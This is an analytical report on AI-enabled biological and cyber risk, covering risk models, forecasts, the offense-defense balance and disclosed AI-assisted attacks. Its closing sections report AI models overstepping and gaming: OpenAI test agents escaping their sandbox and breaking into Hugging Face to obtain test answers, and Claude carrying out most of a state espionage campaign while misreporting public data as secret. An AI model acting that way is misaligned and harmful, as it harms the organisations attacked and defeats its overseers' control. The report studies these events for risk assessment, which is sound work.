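These cases can't show whether states are a greater danger than novices. Anthropic selected them because they were notable, and a related 30-day search looked only at activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. That search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search among private individuals might have found something quite different. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's interpretation without the details it withheld. The company has a commercial interest in keeping users in unsupported countries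 off its service, the stated reason for banning the accounts in the two toxin cases.

### Evidence of intent

Some press coverage went further than the evidence. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote that Anthropic had disrupted "several potential plots", but also reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It treats the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are doing significant dual-use work and evading its controls to use Claude for it, but says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

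The company was worried that users hid their locations and identities, and that one asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. A weapons programme could explain this secrecy, but so could commercial confidentiality or a wish to keep using a service that is unavailable in the researcher's country. The first case was more troubling because the application described the work as civilian although it would take place at a military institute, but armed forces also have defensive reasons to study dangerous viruses.

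Anthropic thinks that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, since a capable user can present the same work as medical research. A novice who announces a wish to kill may therefore be easier to identify than a state programme with a plausible explanation for every experiment. Even the scientists in a state programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned its real aim only after promotion to an inner circle.

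## How likely is an AI-assisted biological attack thought to be?

Forecasters mostly put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at a few tenths of a percent a year. They would put it at around 1 percent if AI models gave novices far more help than the 2025 laboratory trial found. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so these figures combine some data with a lot of judgement about who would try and what would happen if they did.

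### From a test result to a yearly risk

A trial can measure how much a model raises people's chance of success. To turn that into a risk, someone also has to estimate how many people would try and how many others would die if they succeeded. In its simplest form the calculation is:

extra deaths per year = people who try × (chance of success with AI − chance without it) × deaths per success

Luca Righetti, who later co-authored the laboratory trial, published a more detailed model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. The paper considers one narrow scenario, in which up to five people acting on their own make a known virus and start an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six numbers. Righetti estimates the first four separately for biologists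 with laboratory doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

| Input | Biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Good |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Weak |
| Could also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% | Moderate |
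| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Weak |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Weak |
| Average deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Good |

The first row has good evidence from education and income statistics, and the last has good evidence from records of natural pandemics. The other rows are mostly judgement. Past terrorism cases suggested that about 0.01 science graduates per million would attempt an attack each year, and a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested 0.1. When Righetti and his colleagues surveyed experts and forecasters, the answers ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti chose 0.03, and thinks some people who gave very high answers misread the question.

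Public records may also miss many people who wanted to attack. For one toxin, the records show about one US incident every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the US intend to use it.

The absence of past attacks is weak evidence about whether his estimates are right. The estimates imply about a 1 percent chance each year that someone releases such a virus. At that rate, the chance of no release in 25 years would be 78 percent. Even at 5 percent a year, it would be 28 percent.

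The estimates of laboratory success depend partly on how long people persist. Righetti assumes, based on records of terrorist plots and a survey, that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in a month, only 8 percent would still be working after a year. But experts expect most successes among science graduates to come from people who work for at least a year. An AI model that helped only the most patient novices would therefore help few people. To have a large effect, it would have to help novices succeed within three to six months.

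### What the model implies about AI

Righetti then supposes that future AI systems pass two tests. In a three-month laboratory trial, the share of science graduates who can make a known virus rises by ten percentage points when they use the systems. The systems also help such graduates write attack plans that national security experts rate 7 out of 9 on the scale RAND used in its planning exercise. Mid-2025 models seem to have fallen short of the first test, because the actual laboratory trial largely ruled out a ten-point gain even on its simplified tasks.

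Multiplying his central estimates gives the following yearly chance of an epidemic from each group.

| Group | Today | If AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% |

His own totals, 0.15 and 1.05 percent, come from simulations that let every input vary. Trained biologists account for about three quarters of the risk today but only a fifth in the AI scenario. This fits the view that trained people are the greater concern now and that novices could overtake them if models improved enough.

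Besides the ten-point gain, Righetti assumes that AI would double biologists' success rate in the laboratory and make people outside biology twice as likely to try, because they would expect a better chance of success. No experiment has measured either effect. Without the second assumption, the total in the AI scenario would be about 0.69 percent, so that assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase between the two columns.

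The two factors reinforce each other. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 percent and nothing else changes. They stay below 33,000 when only the share who try rises, to one in a million. When both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

His central estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year in the AI scenario. These are averages over many possible years, and in most of those years nobody would die. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, the figure would reach about 52,000, mainly because he assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

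These figures are the medians of his simulations, and the averages would be higher. His 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can vary by factors of ten, the average is about four times the median. A government estimating how many lives a safeguard can be expected to save should use the average.

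Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their typical estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1 percent today to 0.6 percent in the AI scenario, somewhat lower than Righetti's. They had read his draft first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap.

The model leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so the total biological risk from such AI systems could be higher. Righetti thinks the AI scenario would justify specific safeguards but not drastic measures, and that governments should weigh tens of thousands of expected deaths a year against other public health priorities.

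### Who supplies the missing numbers

Other risk modellers face the same problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate risk directly from a model's capabilities. It therefore has experts estimate each input at several levels of AI capability, with a range to show their uncertainty, then discuss and revise their answers. The nuclear power industry also relies on structured expert judgement.

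Specialists know the subject but may be poor at estimating probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, discusses using skilled forecasters or language models that play the part of experts instead. Some participants objected that using language models this way is new and that nobody has validated it. It would also mean using AI models to help estimate the danger of AI models, so a mistaken belief picked up in training could affect both the advice they give and the estimate.

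### The forecasting study of 2025

The largest study of expert opinion on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain levels of ability. The table shows the experts' median estimates.

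| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's exam | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

An increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, or 1.2 percentage points, means 1,200 extra expected deaths a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 people. This is a minimum, because only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people count. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths, the same increase would mean 30,000 extra expected deaths a year.

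In the last row, the experts thought that the two kinds of protection together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. But the safeguards in that scenario include keeping the most capable models proprietary, so the estimate does not apply if anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. If the experts' answers are taken literally, the current risk would therefore be 1.5 percent a year.

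There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. Experts who imagine AI passing the exam by early 2026 may also imagine that it has advanced faster than expected in many other ways, and raise their estimates because of that. The exam result would then be a sign of the added danger but only part of its cause. The experts may also have overestimated what the exam shows about practical ability. They rated a high exam score as slightly more dangerous than a model that lets half of all non-experts make a virus, although making a virus is much closer to an attack. The difference between the medians may be due to chance, but it suggests that the estimates are too rough to compare in detail.

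The choice of participants may have raised the estimates as well. The institute recruited some of the experts from workshops on AI and biosecurity and from biosecurity think tanks, where worry about the subject is probably more common. But the general forecasters, whom it chose for their track records, gave similar answers.

### How the laboratory trial changed the forecasts

The trial of novices gave forecasters a rare chance to check their predictions against a result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 people predicted the trial's outcome and that 65 of them revised their estimates three months later, after learning the result.

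The virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the work best. Their median forecast was that 30 percent of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40 percent with AI as well. General forecasters expected 8 and 16 percent, and the actual results were 7 and 5 percent. Only 17 virologists took part, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to rely on specialists alone for the weakest inputs in a risk model.

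The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the results. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. One trial of 2025 models was apparently not enough to change most people's minds much, which is reasonable given how few participants completed the tasks.

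Estimates varied widely around the median. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The definition also covers accidents, such as a leak from a legitimate laboratory. The chance of a deliberate attack must therefore be smaller than these figures, and the chance of an attack that succeeded only because of AI must be smaller still.

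Parry and colleagues then asked what a new trial with better models would imply. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success would only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because forecasters expect other obstacles to remain and because some of the risk doesn't come from novices.

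Few of them expected such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of novices would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. Forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, but those in the earlier study had underestimated how well it would do on the virology exam. It is therefore hard to know whether their forecasts about the models of 2026 are more likely to be too high or too low.

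### The survey of 272 AI experts

A survey by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland produced much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and can then change their own. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

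One of the 24 categories was AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 percent with efforts to reduce the risk and at more than 20 percent without them. Spread evenly over five years, 12 percent is about 2.5 percent a year, roughly eight times the 0.3 percent in the forecasting study.

The two figures describe different events. The category covers more than help with chemical and biological weapons. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, so an event that killed nobody could count.

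Press coverage has obscured what the estimate means. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the risk at 20 percent over five years and says such harm could kill millions of people. That figure assumes no efforts to reduce the risk, and the definition of harm it uses does not require any deaths.

The survey's other answers are also a reason to treat its estimates with caution. The experts estimated that, without further efforts, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. Many of them overlap, so the combined chance could be far lower, but people who rate risks one at a time may not notice what their answers imply together. The survey is better evidence that AI experts rank weapons and mass harm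 among the most serious risks than of how likely a biological attack is.

### The sceptics' case and what has changed since

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin and colleagues question whether the evidence could support any such estimate. They argue that a confident estimate requires a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a reliable way to test it. They reviewed research on two possible routes to harm: chatbots that help people find information and make plans, and biological tools that help them create something new. They found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and openness. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

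The Active Site trial has since answered part of this criticism by providing the large controlled test of novices that was missing when the sceptics wrote. Its result was closer to their expectations than to those of most forecasters, but it cannot show that their conclusion holds for the much stronger models of late 2026.

Peppin and colleagues had found that an account of the whole risk chain was missing. Righetti's model now provides one for lone attackers, and anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the result changes. But the evidence for three of the model's six inputs is still weak, and a better trial would help with only one of those three, the chance of success in the laboratory.

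Scientists have designed viruses with Evo 2, so one part of the concern about biological tools is no longer speculative, although these viruses are still some way from being weapons.

The complaint about openness is still reasonable. Developers run most tests of the newest models themselves, and they withhold some details because publishing them could help an attacker. Outside researchers can therefore check the risk models more easily than the test results that go into them.

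## Why is a biological attack judged worse than a cyberattack?

Forecasters mostly put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic well below 1 percent, while criminals and governments carry out cyberattacks every day. Anyone who ranks the biological risk higher must believe that a successful biological attack would do enough extra harm to outweigh its rarity.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei gives two reasons for worrying more about biology than about cyberattacks. He thinks that "cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people", at least on the same scale, and that the contest between attack and defence "may be more tractable in cyber" if defenders invest properly. He still expects AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat.

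Anthropic's September 2025 post also names two factors, which only partly overlap with Amodei's. The first is that the consequences of a biological attack could be "unusually severe", because a virus could spread far beyond its first target. The second is that progress in biotechnology may have made materials and equipment easier to get, which affects how likely an attack is rather than how bad it would be. The post compares viruses with weapons that have "more local effects", so Amodei's essay makes the more direct comparison with cyberattacks.

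### Deaths and money

The COVID-19 pandemic, though not an attack, is the best recent measure of the harm a contagious disease can do. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number that past trends would predict. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. The larger figure also includes COVID-19 deaths that went unreported and deaths caused by the pandemic's disruption of health care.

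The two best-known destructive cyberattacks happened in 2017. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US and British governments blamed the second attack, NotPetya, on the Russian military. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying. A White House assessment reported by Wired put the damage at more than $10 billion.

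The WannaCry cyberattack forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur and colleagues, 2019) found no significant rise in deaths. The evidence that ransomware kills comes mainly from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared patients at hospitals under attack with similar patients elsewhere, and estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mostly covers people aged 65 and over, so the total for all patients is probably higher.

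| Event | Estimated harm |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 pandemic, 2020–2023 | 22.1 million excess deaths |
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of millions of dollars to about $8 billion |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016–2021 | 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths |

If the hospital estimate is right, cyberattacks have killed more people this century than bioterrorism has. Amodei's claim about deaths is therefore about what a biological attack could do. Natural pandemics support it, because they show that a contagious disease can kill millions, but the record of past attacks does not.

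Deaths and financial losses can be compared by assuming that a government would spend $10 million to prevent one death. On that scale, the damage from NotPetya equals 1,000 deaths, 200 times the toll of the anthrax letters. The pandemic's excess deaths come to $221 trillion, roughly twice the world's annual output. A cyberattack could easily do more harm than a small biological attack, but it could hardly match a pandemic through financial losses alone.

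Some definitions of catastrophe obscure this difference. The MIT FutureTech survey, for example, counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. If each death is valued at $10 million, the million deaths are a hundred times worse than the $100 billion in losses.

### Two risks with the same average

There could be reasons to treat a cyber risk and a biological risk differently even if they caused the same average harm. For example, a steady risk might kill 1,000 people every year in many small incidents. An open-ended risk with the same average might usually kill nobody but have a 1 in 20 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. Events ten times as deadly would be twenty times as rare, and this pattern would continue with no upper limit.

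| Deaths in one event | Chance in a given year | Contribution to the yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 250 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 125 |
| 10 million | 1 in 160,000 | 62.5 |
| All larger events | About 1 in 3 million | 62.5 |

The contributions add up to 1,000 deaths a year, the same average as the steady risk. But there is a one in three chance that the open-ended risk causes no deaths in 20 years, and a 95 percent chance that no event in that time kills 100,000 people or more. Events of that size account for half the average, so someone who looked only at the past 20 years would probably underestimate the risk.

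A steady risk also gives people a chance to learn. Hospitals that suffer ransomware attacks can improve their backups, and insurers can work out what to charge. With the open-ended risk, people may get no clear warning before the disaster. A very large event also damages the services that people need to survive it, which is one reason excess deaths in the pandemic were so much higher than reported deaths.

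One weakness of this reasoning is that the average depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get deadlier. If events ten times as deadly were thirty times as rare, the average would drop from 1,000 deaths a year to 750. If they were only ten times as rare, each row would contribute 500 deaths, and the average would reach 3,000 even if no event could kill more than a billion people. Nobody has enough data on deliberate epidemics to tell which pattern is closest to the truth. The possibility of an enormous loss justifies some caution, but it isn't enough to determine how much.

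### Spread without further effort

A contagious disease can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, been caught or died. How far it spreads depends mainly on the average number of people each infected person infects, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, R. If 100 people catch the disease at first, the total after n further rounds of infection is:

100 × (1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ)

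The table applies this formula to several invented diseases. It assumes that R stays constant and that plenty of people can still catch the disease.

| People each case infects (R) | Total infected after 5 rounds | Total infected after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 197 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 469 | 686 |
| 1.5 | 2,078 | 17,100 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 204,700 |

When R is below 1, the outbreak dies out by itself. When R is above 1, it grows until people change their behaviour, gain immunity or receive treatment. For the disease with an R of 2, stopping transmission after five rounds instead of ten would prevent 97 percent of the infections.

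Many biological agents don't spread between people. The bacteria in the anthrax letters did not, and Amodei acknowledges that none of the attacks he cites used a contagious agent. In such cases R is effectively zero, and the attack resembles a poisoning. The argument about spread therefore justifies special concern about contagious agents, but not ranking every biological attack above every cyberattack.

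Software can also spread by itself. WannaCry and NotPetya moved between computers without anyone choosing each victim, and NotPetya did great damage outside Ukraine, its apparent target. A computer worm can spread around the world in hours, far faster than any disease.

But worms are often easier to stop than epidemics. A security researcher halted much of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address that the software checked before it ran. Administrators can also disconnect a network, or wipe a computer and reinstall its software. People can isolate themselves during an epidemic, but they still need food, work and medical care, and doctors can't restore an infected patient the way an administrator restores a computer. The stronger argument for ranking biological attacks higher is that a pathogen can kill people as it spreads, while self-spreading software mostly destroys things that people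 can replace.

### Harm that people cannot undo

Organisations can often recover from a cyberattack by restoring their data. The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's largest victims, said it reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It was also lucky. According to Wired, the company found a surviving copy of some essential network data in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack.

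Some harm from cyberattacks is also irreversible. Restoring files doesn't make stolen medical records or military secrets private again, and it can't bring back a patient who died while a hospital's systems were down. The argument about irreversible harm therefore mostly repeats the argument about deaths.

A disease that becomes established can keep killing people for years. WHO estimates that there were still 3.3 million excess deaths in 2023, the fourth year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Old malicious software can also circulate for years, but it mainly threatens computers that nobody has updated, whereas a virus can change as it spreads and infect people who were once immune.

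Amodei's most extreme example is "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary living things. Existing organisms might be unable to digest mirror organisms, which could then multiply out of control and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. In a 2024 report, scientists judged that people could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks creating them would take AI far more capable than today's, and he stresses how uncertain the science is. Mirror life helps explain why some people see no upper limit to biological harm, but it is weak evidence about what a novice with a chatbot could do.

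### How quickly defenders can respond

Amodei's second reason concerns the offense-defense balance, or whether the same investment does more for attackers or defenders. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on defensive technology, expresses it as the cost of an attack divided by the cost of preventing it. If an attack costs three times as much as the defence, the ratio is 3:1 and favours the defender.

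The RAND paper *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (August 2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, identifies five asymmetries between attackers and defenders in biology. According to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, the paper concludes that four of them favour the attacker.

| Asymmetry | Who benefits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attacker | A disease can multiply faster than people can develop and distribute a vaccine |
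| Cost | Attacker | Making a pathogen may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defences cost billions |
| Range of threats | Attacker | An attacker needs one agent, while defenders face more than 1,500 known human pathogens |
| Tolerance for failure | Attacker | An attacker can try again, while one defensive failure could be catastrophic |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defender | Governments and companies have more money and can work openly |

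At least two of these asymmetries do little to distinguish biological attacks from cyberattacks. The blog post opens with the point that cyber defenders must protect every weak point while an attacker needs only one, which is the same problem as the range of threats. Hackers can also fail many times before they get in, probably more safely than a biological attacker, who risks infection or discovery each time.

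The cost comparison can also overstate the attacker's advantage. If an agent cost $500,000 to make and the defences cost $5 billion, the defender would spend 10,000 times as much as the attacker. But the $5 billion would also pay for laboratories, vaccine factories and hospital equipment that protect people from natural diseases, and the $500,000 leaves out what other groups spent on failed attempts. The true ratio may still favour attackers, but by much less.

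The difference in speed is harder to dismiss. Scientists who know a virus's genetic sequence can design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours, according to War on the Rocks. Testing the vaccine, manufacturing it and getting it to whole populations takes much longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days, according to aghuff's *The Defender's Advantage*. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that to 100 days.

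Those 226 days could allow far more infections. If an outbreak started with 100 infections and public health measures slowed it so that the total doubled only every 30 days, there would be about 1,000 infections after 100 days and about 187,000 after 326.

The danger continues after a vaccine arrives. The first COVID-19 vaccines were ready around the end of 2020, but WHO estimates that excess deaths peaked in 2021, at 10.4 million, which it attributes to deadlier variants and overstretched health systems. There were 3.3 million excess deaths in 2023, so 2021 and 2023 together accounted for 13.7 million, or 62 percent of the four-year total.

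In the same newsletter, aghuff argues that a vaccine within 100 days could be decisive against an agent that changes slowly, but much less useful against one that evolves as quickly as influenza. Other defences don't require anyone to identify the agent first. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines such defences, and Amodei mentions better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. Protection already installed in buildings would work from the first day of an outbreak.

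Amodei nonetheless expects only limited help from biological defences for now. RAND (2026) recommended nine layers of protection against AI-enabled biological attacks, including early warning and rapid outbreak response, but cautioned that some safeguards would take years to build. AI models could improve faster than those safeguards can be built.

### Whether software is really easier to defend

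The hope for cyber defence rests on the fact that people can repair software. If a program has N flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find and fix a share d, the number left for attackers to use is:

N × a × (1 − d)

Suppose the program has 100 flaws and AI improves both sides equally.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
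| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

In this example, moderately better AI helps the attacker, but very good AI helps the defender. Medicine has no close equivalent, because scientists cannot fix a weakness in the human immune system just by finding it. They have to develop a vaccine or treatment and deliver it to each person.

The example assumes that everyone installs the fixes, which is far from true. WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the fix. NotPetya exploited the same flaw more than a month later, after WannaCry had made the danger obvious. In the last row of the table, both sides know of 98 flaws, and only the attacker knows of one more. An organisation that has installed none of the fixes is exposed to all 99 of these.

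*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines this problem for "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind in security. It points out that attackers already have more vulnerabilities available than they have the capacity to exploit. If so, some badly protected organisations may be safe only because nobody has had time to attack them, and AI could remove that protection by doing the attackers' work.

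Experts can sometimes produce a vaccine or a patch quickly, but protecting everyone takes much longer. Patches still have the advantage, because copying one costs almost nothing and a company can usually test it without a clinical trial. But while a well-run organisation can patch its systems in days, the slowest may take years.

Researchers disagree about how AI will affect the balance between cyber attack and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer fits them all. A more recent RAND study of future warfare, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, predicts that AI will make military networks more resilient in the long term, but that attackers will always keep some ability to get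 in. These findings are compatible with Amodei's cautious wording, but they don't show that hospitals and small companies will keep up.

### Cyberattacks that could kill

The strongest argument against ranking biological attacks above cyberattacks concerns critical infrastructure, such as power, water and health care. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have significant advantages there, as they do in biology, because they need only one overlooked weakness. Utilities also cannot always patch quickly, since many rely on old equipment that must run day and night.

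Cyberattacks so far have been less severe than people feared. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. An attack that damaged equipment across a large region could last much longer. People would lose heating, clean water and medical care, and thousands or more could die. No cyberattack has done this, so estimates of the worst case are as speculative as those for a deliberate pandemic.

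A long regional blackout would probably kill more people than a biological attack with an agent that does not spread between people. The ranking is easier to defend for a contagious agent, because infected travellers can start outbreaks in other countries. During a pandemic, every country may need the same doctors, equipment and medicines at once. A blackout does not spread through travellers, and repair crews from outside the region can help. A simultaneous attack on many countries' infrastructure would weaken this distinction, but it would also be much harder to organise.

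### Fear of infection

Amodei writes that attackers may avoid biological weapons partly because they fear infecting themselves. That fear would steer them away from contagious agents in particular, and those are the agents that justify ranking biological attacks above cyberattacks.

Fear of a contagious agent would have to make attackers far less likely to choose one to reverse the ranking. If they were 100 times less likely to choose a contagious agent than a cyberattack, but the agent would kill 10,000 times as many people, it would still account for 100 times as many expected deaths. The fear also would not deter someone who wants to die or believes that the world should end.

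Fear of infecting its own population may not always deter a government from using a contagious weapon. The Course Correct describes a hypothetical poor state that has never used its contagious weapons because the disease would come back across the border. A neighbour then builds impenetrable walls to keep out invaders. Because the walls also stop the disease from returning, the poor state can now attack more safely. Secretly vaccinating its own population could have the same effect. Amodei also worries that biology may one day allow more selective attacks, which would weaken the deterrent further.

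### Where chemical weapons fall

Chemical weapons do not reproduce, so an attacker who wants to harm twice as many people generally needs more material or a more effective release. The victims of Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo did not start new outbreaks in other cities.

That limit can still be high. In 1984, an accidental leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A chemical attack could therefore kill far more people than any known cyberattack has, though far fewer than a pandemic could. Aum's record also suggests that small groups may find chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones, so a chemical attack could be more likely even though its worst case is smaller.

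Policies based on severity alone might put chemical weapons in a separate category. Company policies group them with biological weapons partly because governments have long treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one field. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) still uses that grouping in a research agenda for the US military. The grouping is also practical, because protective equipment can help against both kinds of weapon, and toxins from living organisms fall under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

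Developers can use the same safeguards against several threats without treating them as equally severe. Anthropic's strengthened protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 covered tasks related to all four kinds of weapon. But its tests and safeguards focused first on biological weapons because it thought the consequences could be so severe.

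## Do the AI-enabled cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026 change that ranking?

When Amodei ranked biology above cyberattacks in January 2026, Anthropic had disclosed one large cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI model. By October it had described several more, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company without anyone telling them to. No AI-enabled biological attack was publicly known, so the evidence for the biological risk still consisted of tests, forecasts and argument.

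### Attacks by people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

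These attackers were not novices. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found secret information that was already public. The case is good evidence that a model can replace much of a hacking team for people who know how to run one, but weak evidence about whether it can do the same for novices.

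Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider range of attackers. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Other attackers seem to have been affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another company.

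Anthropic concludes from these cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop notes that the cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that how users organised the models' work, rather than their technical skill, now distinguished high-risk users from low-risk ones.

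The cases don't fully support such a strong conclusion. Anthropic selected them because they were notable. It defines uplift here as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, but it had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same people would have done without Claude. Criminals were already breaking into badly protected systems and extorting their owners before they had AI models. The cases are better evidence that models let such people work faster and on a larger scale. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

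Even if AI has closed the skill gap in hacking, it may not have done so in biology, where a novice still has to carry out the model's advice in a laboratory.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. They had got out of their isolated test environment and broken in to get the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

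No person chose Hugging Face as a target, so the attack was a failure of control rather than misuse. OpenAI concludes that abilities AI models had previously shown in simulations also work against real systems.

The incident is poor evidence of what novices can do with AI. OpenAI's researchers had set up the test, supplied the computing power and made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. One of the models was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. A novice with an ordinary chatbot account has none of these advantages.

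There is no known biological equivalent of these AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous organism.

### How fast cyber capability is growing

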